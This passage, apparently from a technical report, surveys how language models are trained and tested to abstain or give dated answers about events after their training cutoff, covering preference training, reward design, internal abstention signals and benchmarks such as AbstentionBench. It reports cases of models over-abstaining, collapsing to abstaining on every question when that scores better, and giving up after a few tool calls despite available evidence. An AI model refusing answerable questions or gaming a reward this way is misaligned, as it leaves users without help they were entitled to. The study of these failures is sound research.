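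The labels also describe only the model that produced them. Suppose a developer builds such a dataset for the model in the example, whose cutoff is June 2026. The question about who won in Wexcombe gets "I am unsure", because the result came after the cutoff. The next model's training data runs up to March 2027 and may include the result many times, so the old example would train that model to express doubt about an answer it has learned. The opposite error can happen with Corrick Instruments. If Joan Pickett left in August 2026, the old dataset still contains her name followed by "I am sure", so fine-tuning would teach the new model an outdated answer that its own pre-training data contradicts. Zhang and colleagues did not test a later model, but both errors follow from how the method makes its labels. Copying examples from another company's model carries the same risk.

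A developer can avoid these errors by keeping the questions and reference answers, throwing away the labels and running each new model on the questions again. The reference answers also need dates, because the model's answer "Joan Pickett" is right according to the June answers, and so gets the label "I am sure", but may be wrong according to the December ones. The variant without reference answers doesn't help, because the model says "Joan Pickett" all ten times.

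Models with a search tool need training examples that include search results. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, gave models of about 7 billion parameters sets of retrieved documents. When every document was irrelevant, the models tended to refuse questions that they could answer without any documents. R-Tuning made this worse. In-context fine-tuning reduced the problem. Its training examples include both useful and useless documents, and the target is a refusal only when the answer is in neither the model's memory nor the documents. Refusals improved, but calibration and accuracy did not always improve with them. Still, the result suggests that a model whose search for Corrick Instruments finds nothing useful should be trained to fall back on "Joan Pickett, as of June 2026" instead of refusing.

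### Learning from pairs of answers

Preference training shows the model two answers to the same question and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. This suits questions about unseen events, because the developer doesn't need to know who won in Wexcombe to mark an invented winner as worse than an honest "I don't know."

Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, used this approach to teach models about events that never happened. Their benchmark, ParallelEvents, describes 41 fictional events dated 2030 to 2035, including a football World Cup, a British general election and a series of natural disasters. Plausible future events, such as a typhoon in 2032, avoid two problems. Real news would soon enter the training data of newer models and spoil the test, and changing an established fact, such as by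 moving the United Kingdom to Oceania, would contradict thousands of other things a model has learned. The researchers checked the events by hand and edited about 35% of the people, places and other entities in them for consistency.

The SYNAPSE training method has two stages. A larger model, GPT-4.1, first writes news articles about the events, and the smaller model learns to predict their text, as in pre-training. GPT-4.1 then writes questions with pairs of answers.

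| Subject of the question | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| A fact from an event in the articles | The right answer, with reasoning | An outdated answer, an invented one or a needless abstention |
| A detail the articles omit, such as the temperature that day | What the model knows about the event, and a statement that it lacks this detail | An invented detail |
| A different invented event dated 2030 to 2035 | A statement that the model has no record of it | A confident account of it |
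| A different invented event dated 2036 or later | A statement that it falls after the model's cutoff of December 2035 | A confident account of it |

The last two rows teach the model to treat a missing memory differently before and after its cutoff.

For a question x with a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋, the loss, which training tries to reduce, is

pair loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)) − log(π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x))])

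Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives to an answer, π₀(y|x) is the probability from a frozen copy made before this stage, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. The constant β, which the researchers set to 0.1, controls how strongly the loss responds to this change.

Suppose the preferred answer is an abstention and the rejected one is an invented election result. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the abstention ten times as likely as before and the invented result a tenth as likely, the loss falls to 0.49.

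The full loss adds the average for pairs about events in the articles, the average for pairs about unknown events and details, and a term that keeps the preferred answers likely in absolute terms:

total loss = average pair loss (known) + average pair loss (unknown) + λ × average of −log π(y₊|x)

The researchers set λ to 0.1. Without the last term, the model could reduce the loss by making both answers less likely, as long as the rejected one fell further.

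### What SYNAPSE achieved

After learning 542 new facts with SYNAPSE, Llama 3.1 8B answered 74% of the questions about the events correctly. Zheng and colleagues report that the same model answered only 17.09% correctly and abstained 72.53% of the time with methods that leave the model unchanged and retrieve from a network of linked facts.

The paper gives two accounts of that second figure. It first describes the model as abstaining even when the relevant facts were present, but its results section explains that the methods often failed to retrieve those facts, in which case abstaining was correct. Simpler methods that put the facts straight into the prompt gave the same model an average accuracy of 63%, so Llama did not generally ignore facts it was given. With these methods, it still abstained on 44% of questions about an event's consequences, which required it to draw an inference. The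 results therefore show that the model abstained too often mainly when a question went beyond the stated facts.

The researchers tested abstention separately, with 258 questions about unknown events and missing details. SYNAPSE raised the original models' abstention rate from 81% to 83% for Llama and from 67% to 75% for Gemma 3 4B, but lowered it from 77% to 66% for OLMo 3 7B. The abstention pairs are still valuable, because training on news without them can nearly eliminate abstention. In a smaller test with 150 facts, a Llama model trained only on the articles abstained on 1.4% of the unanswerable questions. Adding recent news to a finished model could therefore make it more likely to invent other news.

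The results also depend on the share of training pairs that favour abstention and on how the data is mixed. When the researchers raised that share from 10% to 50% of the event pairs, the abstention rate rose by nearly 53% and accuracy on the event questions fell by 6.2%. They also mixed the event pairs with general preference data, which helps a model keep its other abilities. Alternating between the two at every training step gave 90% accuracy on the event questions but only 3% abstention on the unanswerable ones. Alternating in blocks of 100 steps gave 78% accuracy and 83% abstention. The researchers suspect that mixing at every step diluted the abstention examples.

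A developer would need to change SYNAPSE before using it for real unseen events. The preferred answers give December 2035 as the cutoff, which would have to be replaced with the real model's own date. The pairs also teach the model to reject an old answer only where the new one is available. For Corrick Instruments after June, the developer wants the model to prefer "Joan Pickett, as of June 2026" to "Joan Pickett", rather than learn a new name.

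### How rewards produce guessing or silence

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a program scores them. Suppose a correct answer earns c, a wrong one loses w and an abstention earns a. If the model has a probability p of being right, it should answer when

p > (a + w) / (c + w)

When c and w are both 1, the threshold is (1 + a)/2. The table applies this threshold to the earlier set of 100 questions, where the model has a 95% chance of being right about each of 60 stable facts and a 60% chance for each of 40 changeable ones.

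| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Questions worth answering |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | All 100, and any wild guess |
| −0.5 | 25% | All 100 |
| 0 | 50% | All 100 |
| 0.3 | 65% | The 60 stable ones |
| 0.95 | 97.5% | None |

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these settings on two small models, IBM's Granite 3.3 2B and Alibaba's Qwen3 4B. The questions came from medical entrance exams, and the researchers added "I don't know" to the four options for each.

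| Reward for abstaining | Granite: correct, wrong, abstained | Qwen3: correct, wrong, abstained |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 49%, 51%, 0% | 61%, 39%, 0% |
| −0.25 | 46%, 46%, 7% | 60%, 33%, 7% |
| 0 | 15%, 6%, 78% | 56%, 27%, 16% |
| 0.3 | 0%, 0%, 100% | 48%, 10%, 41% |

When the reward for abstaining is −0.5, the threshold for answering is 25%, which a random guess among four options already reaches, so neither model had any reason to abstain. Granite's abrupt switch to abstaining probably comes from its low accuracy. Before training, it got 46.8% of the questions right when it had to answer all of them, for an average score of −0.064 per question. A model that can't tell its good answers from its bad ones can only choose between answering everything and always abstaining. For Granite, always abstaining is better once the reward for it exceeds −0.064. Qwen3 started with 67.5% correct, an average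 score of 0.35, so it would have scored lower by always abstaining even at a reward of 0.3.

Qwen3 also learned something about which questions to skip. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 71% before training, with the "I don't know" option available, to 82% at a reward of 0.3. For Granite at a reward of −0.25, this accuracy barely changed, from 48% to 50%, so most of its abstentions did little to remove errors. The test set had only about 100 questions, so small differences are unreliable, but the jump to abstaining on every question is too large to be chance.

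### Why a model may never discover abstention

Jha and colleagues used group relative policy optimization, in which the model attempts each question several times and training favours the attempts that score above the group's average. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention −0.25. If eight attempts include four right answers, three wrong ones and one abstention, the average is 0.09, so training makes abstaining less likely. If only two are right and five are wrong, the average is −0.41 and abstaining becomes more likely. When all eight attempts earn the same score, the model learns nothing from them.

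A model that never abstains therefore can't learn to abstain. On open-ended mathematics problems, only 0.03% of Granite's replies before training were "I don't know", so with eight attempts per problem, about one problem in 400 would include an abstention. After training with a reward of −0.25, the model never abstained, although it solved 66% of the problems, up from 46%.

The researchers tried to fix this by first fine-tuning the model on examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". With a lower abstention reward of −0.5, Granite then abstained on 39% of the mathematics problems but got only 57% of its remaining answers right. When the researchers instead chose the examples from the model's own mistakes, as in R-Tuning, it got only 39% of its remaining answers right. They blame the large number of abstentions, about 60% of the model's answers after fine-tuning, and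 suggest limiting "I don't know" examples to 20% or 30% of the total.

For unseen events, the date of the reference answers matters as much as the size of the reward. In the earlier example, the model knew 38 of the 40 changeable facts at its cutoff, and 14 of those had changed by December. If the program scores answers against the June facts, answering a changeable question earns 0.9 on average. If it uses the December facts, the same answers earn 0.2. Abstaining earns 0.3, so training on the June scores teaches the model to answer, while training on the December scores teaches it to abstain. A reward with only three values also can't teach the model to date its answers.

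### Time questions with no answer in the passage

In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models to abstain on questions about time. They used TimeQA, a set of more than 20,000 questions about facts that change, each paired with a long passage. Some of the questions have no answer, such as who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967. GPT-4o named Pierre Fabre, but the dataset dates that marriage from 1968 to 1974.

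These questions can't be answered from the supplied passage, which is a different problem from asking about events missing from the training data. A model can work out that the Karina question has no answer by reading carefully. The Wexcombe election does have a winner, but the model's training data doesn't include the name. "No Answer" is a fine reply to the Karina question, but it would make a user in Wexcombe think that nobody had won. TimeQA therefore tests how well a model compares dates and reports missing evidence, but not whether it can identify events that its training data doesn't cover.

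The researchers found that ordinary fine-tuning made models overconfident. It reduced needless abstentions, but the models answered more of the unanswerable questions. In their other approach, they first trained the model to imitate examples of step-by-step reasoning, about 2,000 for the easier set of questions or about 1,000 for the harder set, and then used reinforcement learning. A correct "No Answer" earned 1 point, and an answer to an answerable question earned up to 2 points, depending on how closely it matched the reference. Answering an unanswerable question or abstaining on an answerable one earned nothing. The model also got half a point for using the right format.

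This training produced more correct abstentions than ordinary fine-tuning on the easier questions, but on the harder ones it led the model to answer more unanswerable questions. Overall accuracy improved in both cases. A Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters gave exactly the right response to 43% of the easier questions, compared with 40% for the much larger but now old GPT-4o.

The model abstained more often when a larger share of its training questions were unanswerable. With the original training data, 12.4% of which was unanswerable questions, the model correctly abstained on 123 of the 322 unanswerable test questions and wrongly abstained on 228 of the 2,544 answerable ones. When the researchers raised the share to 50%, it abstained on every test question.

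The reward helps explain this collapse. Suppose a model early in training averages 0.8 points on answerable questions. If 12.4% of questions are unanswerable, always answering earns about 0.70 points per question and always abstaining earns 0.12. If half are unanswerable, always answering earns 0.40 and always abstaining earns 0.50. Abstaining is then the easier way to score well, and once the model abstains on every attempt, it stops learning anything else.

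The skill did not carry over to other kinds of question. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that doesn't focus on time, the original model abstained on 83% of the unanswerable questions. After reinforcement learning on the easier time questions, it abstained on fewer than 1%. The original model was too cautious, since it also abstained on about 71% of the answerable questions, but the trained model was hardly cautious at all. A developer shouldn't expect training on passages to teach a model what to say about Wexcombe.

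### What happens inside the model

If a model contains some sign that it can't answer, training only has to connect that sign to what it says. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for such signs in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used questions with no definite answer, passages that lacked the answer and multi-step questions with a supporting document removed. Just before each model began its reply, they calculated

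margin = highest score for a token that starts an answer − highest score for a token that starts an abstention

A model leans towards answering when the margin is zero or more, and this rule matched its full reply in 97.6% of cases. In a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the answerable one had the higher margin about 81% of the time on average. However, 27% of unanswerable questions had a margin of zero or more, so the models partly distinguished the two kinds of question but did not always act on the difference.

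The researchers traced this to a small group of components, typically about 5% of each model's attention heads and feed-forward layers. Components that promote answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that promote abstaining acted later, often too weakly to reverse the decision. Strengthening the later ones reduced answers to unanswerable questions from about 30% to 20%, but raised needless abstentions from 32% to about 42%. A small classifier that read the components separately raised the share of correct decisions from 69% to 81% and cut needless abstentions to 13%.

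Models that reason before answering show a similar gap. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, gave five of them mathematics problems with missing or unrealistic conditions. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from a model's internal state whether a problem had an answer. Most of the probes were more than 80% accurate by the end of the reasoning. But the models often invented the missing information or kept reasoning until they ran out of space. When the researchers interrupted models that were stuck reasoning and asked for an answer, the models correctly abstained at some point in more than half of the cases.

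Liu and colleagues then used a probe to decide when to steer a model towards abstaining. On one set of problems, this raised the abstention rate of Qwen3 14B from 54% to 78%, while its accuracy on solvable problems fell by less than 2 percentage points. This result is better evidence than the probe alone, because a probe can detect information that doesn't affect the model's behaviour.

Together these studies make a good case that models can register that a question is unanswerable even when their answers don't show it. However, the problems all either had something visibly missing or had no definite answer. A question about Corrick Instruments looks complete, and the model already has a name it can give. Pletenev and colleagues found only a weak link between a model's uncertainty and whether an answer changes over time, so training may have little signal to use unless the model also considers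 the date.

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, compared three reasons to abstain: an ambiguous question, missing knowledge and a harmful request. For each reason they built 64 pairs of questions that differed only in the part that gave the model a reason to abstain. In one pair, the first question was who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and the second was who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that doesn't exist. They subtracted the model's average internal state for the answerable questions from its average for the others. The difference was a direction they could add to the model's internal state, or remove from it, while the model was running.

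Itai and colleagues steered Qwen3 4B using directions for different reasons to abstain. Adding a direction in the middle layers generally made the model abstain more, and subtracting it made the model abstain less. The direction for one reason also affected abstention for the others. Training a model to refuse fewer harmless requests could therefore make it admit ignorance less often, though the study tested steering, not training. It also used made-up books and people to represent missing knowledge. A model may recognise that it doesn't know about these more easily than it recognises that it missed a real event, such as a chief executive's departure.

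### A recipe for the training data

The recipe below is an inference from these studies and the earlier sections. None of the studies tested the whole recipe, and they provide no direct evidence on withholding the date or on mixing true and false user reports.

The developer would start with a collection of facts, each with the dates when it became true and stopped being true. The collection should include facts that changed long before the model's cutoff, shortly before it and after it. For the last group, the developer can use real events from the months between the end of pre-training and the release, and can invent more. The table shows examples for the model with a cutoff at the end of June 2026.

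| Question or request | Date in the prompt | Preferred reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of Alaska | 5 December 2026 or none | "Juneau." | "Juneau, but this may have changed." |
| Who runs Corrick Instruments | 5 December 2026 | "Joan Pickett, as of June 2026." | "Joan Pickett." |
| Who won in Wexcombe | 5 October 2026 | "The town doesn't vote until 3 November." | An invented winner |
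| Who won in Wexcombe | 5 December 2026 | "There should be a result by now, but I don't know who won." | "The town will vote on 3 November." |
| Who won in Wexcombe | None | "The vote was due on 3 November 2026, which has probably passed, but I don't know who won." | "The town will vote on 3 November." |
| A farewell letter to Daniel Orme, who the user says died in September | 5 December 2026 | The letter | "Daniel Orme is alive." |
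| A press release saying that Pickett left in March 2026 | 5 December 2026 | "My information shows her still in charge in June. Could you check the date?" | The press release, with no comment |

Most examples should come in groups that differ in only one respect, such as the date. Itai and colleagues found that their steering directions had stronger effects when they came from closely matched questions than from unrelated ones, and training may also benefit from close matching. If every prompt with a December date also concerned an election, the model could learn to hedge about elections and ignore the date.

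Even when the developer knows who won in Wexcombe, a preferred reply shouldn't name the winner unless the prompt does. Otherwise the example would teach the model to state facts it never learned, the habit R-Tuning is meant to prevent. In examples with search results, the reply should use the new name when a document contains it and give the dated answer when every document is irrelevant.

How training should treat true and false reports depends on whether the event came before or after the cutoff. If it came before, the model can often check the report against what it knows, as in the Pickett example. If it came after, the model can't distinguish a false report, such as one that Orme died in September, from a true one. The preferred reply must be the same for both, because different replies would train the model to guess or to rely on accidental clues in the wording. The proportion of false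 reports matters when the reward depends on whether a report was true. In the earlier calculation, about 76% of the messages about Orme's death were correct. If the developer made half of these messages false in the training data, the model would learn to trust its users too little.

In reinforcement learning, the developer can reward each answer according to the estimated chance that the fact still holds, since they can't wait two years to see which answers have gone stale. For a prompt dated 5 December 2026, the dated answer about Pickett scores only slightly more than the flat one under the scoring used in the earlier comparison. For a prompt dated at the end of June 2028, the chance that she is still there falls to about 74%, so the flat answer scores −0.05 and the dated one 0.62. Training on prompts dated throughout the model's likely period of use would teach it to add the date sooner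 for facts that change quickly.

Examples in which the model withholds an answer could initially make up 20% to 30% of the question-answering data, though the right share will depend on the reward. At 12.4%, most unanswerable questions in TimeQA still got answers, and at 50% the model stopped answering. Dated answers shouldn't count towards the share, since they give the user a name. The developer should run each new model on the questions to rebuild the labels, and measure abstention after every later stage of training. When Zheng and colleagues mixed in general data at every step, the resulting model had their highest accuracy on the event questions but an abstention rate of 3%, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have chosen it.

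## Testing the behaviour

A test that counts only abstentions gives full marks to a model that refuses every question, so it is as misleading as a test that counts only right answers. A developer needs questions that the model should answer, questions that it can't, and scores that depend on both.

### Matching the questions

Suppose the developer tests the model in the example on 5 December 2026, just over five months after its cutoff. The most informative questions come in pairs that differ in only one respect.

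| What differs | One version | The other version | How the replies should differ without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side of the cutoff | Who won a mayoral election in November 2025 | Who won in Wexcombe in November 2026 | The model names the 2025 winner but says that it doesn't know who won in Wexcombe |
| Whether the fact changed | Who runs a company that replaced its chief executive in August | Who runs a similar company that didn't | Only in the names |
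| Whether the event is real | A letter about a real death in September | A letter about an invented death in September | Only in the names |
| The date | Who runs Corrick Instruments, with the date in the prompt | The same question without the date | Only in what the model assumes about today's date |

A developer can ask a model who runs each of two companies, only one of which replaced its chief executive in August, after the model's supposed training cutoff. Without a search tool, the model can't tell which one did. If, over many such pairs, it abstains much more often for the companies with a new chief executive, either the wording reveals the change or the training data extends later than the developer thinks. With search, the replies should differ, so the developer should run the pairs both with and without it.

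The share of changed facts in the test also affects measured calibration. If half the companies in the test have a new chief executive, half of the model's flat answers will be stale, although the real figure after six months would be about 7%. A model that correctly gives each name a 93% chance of still being current would then look badly overconfident. The developer can avoid this by choosing the companies first and checking afterwards which ones have changed, but at 7%, finding 200 changed facts would mean checking almost 2,900 companies. It takes less work to collect extra changed facts and weight the changed and unchanged groups by their real shares when calculating calibration.

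Invented events, such as those that Zheng and colleagues dated to the 2030s, stay unknown to models for longer than real news, but a test that uses them should also include true reports. *FutureBench* (2026) gave models passages about events before and after their cutoffs, some with a false answer planted in them. Without a passage, the models answered only 1.3% to 10% of questions about the later events correctly, which confirmed that they lacked the answers. When the prompt asked for the passage to be checked, Claude 3.7 stopped adopting the false answer in 247 cases, but 243 of those replies became abstentions and only four became correct answers. With true passages, the same prompt lowered its accuracy from 71.6% to 56.0%. A test with only false passages would have missed this drop in accuracy.

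### Working out the scores

Suppose the test has 200 questions about unseen events, such as who won in Wexcombe, and 200 that the model could answer. The model abstains on 150 of the first group and 30 of the second. Four figures describe the result:

recall = abstentions on unseen events / questions about unseen events = 150/200 = 75%

precision = abstentions on unseen events / all abstentions = 150/180 = 83%

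F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.79

over-abstention = abstentions on answerable questions / answerable questions = 30/200 = 15%

With 200 questions in each group, recall could vary by about 6 percentage points either way by chance, so another model with 78% recall isn't clearly better.

F1 combines recall and precision in one number, but it depends on the mix of questions. The table compares this model with one that always abstains.

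| Questions in the test | F1 of the model in the example | F1 of always abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 200 unseen, 200 answerable | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| 320 unseen, 80 answerable | 0.84 | 0.89 |

In the second test, a useless model that always abstains scores higher than the model in the example. Recall and over-abstention don't depend on the mix of questions, so the developer should report both. In either test, recall minus over-abstention is 60 percentage points for the model in the example and zero for the one that always abstains.

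### AbstentionBench

The largest public test of abstention comes from Meta. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, combined 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions and tested 20 models. The questions fall into six groups:

- questions whose answer nobody knows, such as which country will host the 2050 Olympics
- questions with a false premise, such as when George Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*
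- questions of opinion
- questions with missing context, such as a physics problem about a ladder of unstated length
- questions whose intent is unclear
- "stale" questions, whose answers have changed since training

Most of the datasets already existed. For three of them, the researchers took ordinary maths and science problems and deleted everything before the final question, keeping the original problems as answerable counterparts. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified each reply as an abstention or not. Its classifications matched human labels on 88% of a sample of replies.

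The table shows average accuracy on answerable questions and average recall for seven of the models.

| Model | Accuracy | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 74% | 68% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill, built on Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1, built on Qwen2.5 32B | 80% | 43% |

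Size made almost no difference to recall. The Llama model with 405 billion parameters did only 2 percentage points better than the one with 8 billion.

Training for reasoning made recall much worse. It fell by 20 points from Llama 3.3 to the DeepSeek model and by 28 points from Qwen2.5 to s1.1. The 24% drop that the paper reports is the average of these two, in percentage points. The s1.1 model identified the missing length in the ladder problem, but tried several common lengths and chose an answer anyway. Allowing it more reasoning on such problems generally raised its accuracy but lowered its recall or left it unchanged.

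This result comes from two open models, so it is weaker evidence about reasoning in general than the headline suggests. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had a recall of 66%, close to GPT-4o's 69%, though the two aren't a matched pair. The developers of the Tülu models published a version from each stage of post-training, and in those models reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers lowered recall by only 1 or 2 points.

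A system prompt that listed reasons to abstain raised recall without much loss of precision. It included a line very like Anthropic's early instruction to answer as a well-informed person from the cutoff date would if they were talking to someone from "the above date". But the only date in the published prompt is the cutoff, so the improvement doesn't show what the models would do if they could compare the cutoff with the current date.

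### What the stale questions measure

The stale questions come partly from FreshQA, a question set that Vu and colleagues sorted by how often the answers change. Kirichenko and colleagues compared its reference answers from 28 October 2024 with those from 18 December 2024. The model should abstain on questions whose answers changed between the two dates and answer the rest.

To do well under this labelling, a model would have to know which answers had changed, and then it would have little need to abstain. Suppose that 40 questions are about facts that change every year or so, and that 14 of the answers have changed. The model can't tell which 14. If it abstains on all 40, its recall is 100%, but its precision is only 35% and its F1 is 0.52. If it answers all 40, its recall is zero.

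The labels also use the same dates for every model. The researchers chose December 2024 because it falls after the latest cutoff of any model in the test, but GPT-4o had a declared cutoff of October 2023. A question whose answer changed in March 2024 and then stayed the same counts as answerable, although GPT-4o might never have seen the new answer. If GPT-4o sensibly abstained, the benchmark would record an error.

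On these questions, more accurate models tended to abstain less often when they should have. The labelling is probably part of the reason. A model that answers more of the unchanged questions gets more of them right, but because it can't tell which questions were changed, it also answers more of the changed ones. The correlation therefore doesn't show that knowing more makes a model worse at judging what it knows.

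The definition of abstention causes another problem. For questions whose answers change with time, the judge's instructions accept a reply that gives an approximate answer with a disclaimer about the cutoff. All three of these replies would count as abstentions:

- "I can't tell you who runs the company."
- "Joan Pickett, as of June 2026."
- "Joan Pickett, but my information may be out of date."

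The benchmark doesn't distinguish a refusal from the dated answer, although the scoring used earlier to choose a form of answer gives a refusal 0 and the dated answer 0.74 on 5 December.

The rule may also explain why Llama 3.1 8B already had 95% recall on the full set of stale questions, a level the researchers call saturated, because a model can earn the point by habitually mentioning its cutoff. Not every model had this habit. When asked for the most recent president anywhere to lose a bid for re-election, an old OLMo model named "President Hillary Clinton".

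Other tests use the opposite rule. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), which tests robots that answer questions about their surroundings, instructs its judge to count a hedged guess or an answer with a disclaimer as an answer. A model that attached a date to every reply would have a recall of 100% under one rule and 0% under the other.

A developer can avoid the choice by recording the form and truth of each reply separately. The labels for form would be the ones in this report's comparison of answers, plus denial, as when ChatGPT told Earp that Machado hadn't won. *DeclineCraft* (2026) also separates denial from abstention. If a model says that a product doesn't exist because it has no record of it, the benchmark doesn't count the reply as an abstention, even if the product didn't exist at the cutoff. The labels for truth would record whether the answer was right at the cutoff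 and whether it is right today. "Joan Pickett, as of June 2026" would be labelled a dated answer that was right at the cutoff, whatever has happened since.

### Results for newer models

Wizwand's *Abstention on AbstentionBench FreshQA* lists scores from May 2026 for three models released in late 2025. The scores appear to come from *TIAR* (2026), which trained Llama 3.1 8B to abstain and compared it with commercial models. The published percentages fit a test of 100 questions, 56 with changed answers and 44 with unchanged ones. The table shows the corresponding counts and adds a row for a model that always abstains.

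| Model | Abstained on changed (of 56) | Abstained on unchanged (of 44) | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41 | 12 | 0.75 | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with TIAR | 40 | 21 | 0.68 | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 6 | 0.49 | 70% |
| Gemini 3 | 11 | 0 | 0.33 | 82% |
| Always abstaining | 56 | 44 | 0.72 | 0% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat the model that always abstains, and its margin was small enough that it could be due to chance. Ranking the models by accuracy almost reverses their ranking by F1, as in the original study.

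Some of the answers that lowered Gemini 3's score may have been correct. All three commercial models came out at least nine months after December 2024, so they may have learned some of the changed answers in training. If Gemini 3 gave a new answer, it was right but was scored as a failure because the label was old. The table doesn't show how often this happened.

The ranking was different on questions whose labels don't expire. Wizwand lists Gemini 3 first on questions with a false premise, with a recall of 67%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 59% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 56%. It lists all three with a recall above 80% on questions that nobody can answer.

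The strongest models of autumn 2026 have been tested on other kinds of missing knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) consists of factual questions from fields such as law, health and business. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Abstaining scores zero, so a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

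Fable 5.1 answers 68% of the questions correctly, the highest share of any model, but its net score of 46 means that it answers about 22% wrongly. It leaves only about 10% unanswered or partly answered. Gemini 4 Carbon's figures imply that it answers about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly, and leaves the rest unanswered or partly answered. It has the higher net score because it declines more of the questions that it would have got wrong.

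The same page reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of the questions a model didn't get right that it answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest, at 4%. This rate should also be read alongside another figure, because a model that refuses every question has a rate of zero. A very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate (1%) in the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*.

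Some other current models abstain far too often. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, then replaced the correct option with a wrong one. With the correct option present, ChatGPT Astra abstained 63% of the time, the Claude models 36% to 49%, the Gemini models about 6% and two other ChatGPT models almost never. Removing the correct option raised these rates by only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points. This rise equals recall minus over-abstention, and would be 60 points for the model in the worked example. Abstention rates depended much more on the model than on whether the correct option was present.

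*EarthRecord* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on questions about satellite images. On questions that needed a map, the model replied "insufficient evidence" in 58.5% of runs, although the evidence was available. When it did answer, it was right 98% of the time. On the wider set of questions about recognising features, it usually gave up after two or three tool calls, mostly without looking at an image. A lower threshold for answering would have turned many of its abstentions into correct answers.

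Current models vary widely in how readily they abstain on these tests, which is a reason to measure the behaviour directly for unseen events. None of the tests includes questions about events after the model's cutoff, so they don't show how often a model gives stale answers.

### Errors by the judge

A model used to judge the replies may also lack information about the event. If a tested model finds the winner in Wexcombe by searching, a judge with an older cutoff may mark the name as made up. It may also accept a made-up name that sounds plausible. The judge therefore needs the reference answer, the dates between which it was true, today's date and the tested model's cutoff.

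Some studies depend on the judge model not knowing about the events, so researchers have to check that it doesn't. Before Guo and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to judge claims about recent events, they asked it about 20 events and excluded the 12 it reported knowing. Because this relies on the model's own report, it is safer to also ask it factual questions about each event and check whether it answers correctly more often than chance.

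Even a judge with the right information makes mistakes, and these can be large at an accuracy of 88%. AbstentionBench's judge found 83% of the real abstentions in the sample, and 86% of the replies it labelled as abstentions were correctly labelled. Together, these three figures imply that it mislabelled about 9% of ordinary answers as abstentions.

In the worked example, such a judge would count about 129 abstentions on unseen events instead of 150, and about 40 on answerable questions instead of 30. Measured recall would fall from 75% to 64%, measured over-abstention would rise from 15% to 20%, and F1 would fall from 0.79 to 0.70. Larger judges didn't solve the problem. GPT-4o mislabelled fewer answers as abstentions but missed more real abstentions, and its overall accuracy was 89%.

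AbstentionBench also gives the judge a label showing whether the model was supposed to abstain. It warns the judge that this label can be wrong, but the label could still bias the judge towards the expected result in doubtful cases. A judge that only has to classify the form of the reply doesn't need the label.

Newer graders can do much better on short answers. Moon compared two automatic graders with checked labels for 240 replies. A language model, Qwen3-30B, matched 97.1% of the labels, while a program that searched for matching names and set phrases matched 83.8%. Switching to the program changed the conclusion for two of the study's main hypotheses. A developer should therefore label a few hundred replies by hand, including some dated and conditional answers, before trusting any grader.

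### Questions that leak and tests that expire

The wording of a question can reveal what it is meant to test. A model can infer from "Who replaced Joan Pickett?" that she left, and might suspect it from "Is Joan Pickett still in charge?" "Who runs Corrick Instruments?" gives no such clue. The developer can check for less obvious clues by training a small program to predict from the wording alone which facts have changed. If the program succeeds, the model can use the same clues.

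Offering abstention as an option can also distort the result. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) added "Cannot be determined" to multiple-choice questions that all had a correct answer. On one set of science questions, an ordinary small model chose it 7% of the time. A preference-trained version of the model chose it 86.5% of the time, and its accuracy fell by 49 percentage points. Some of the test should therefore use plain questions that don't mention abstaining, as most users would ask them.

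A question about a real event stops being unanswerable when a new model learns the answer. If the next model's training data runs to March 2027, it should be able to answer the question about the Wexcombe election, which the earlier model couldn't. The developer can keep the question, store the event's date with it, and work out the right label for each model from its cutoff. The best cutoff to use is the effective one, as LLMLagBench measures it. Events from the few months around it are best reported separately, because a model may have learned about some of them and not others.

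Publishing the questions can make a test less reliable, since the answers may end up in training data. Artificial Analysis checks for this by keeping some of its questions private. Across 86 models in October 2026, scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points, so publication had not visibly inflated the results. Questions about unseen events are harder to protect, because news reports contain the answers even if the test stays secret.

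### Telling a model to forget

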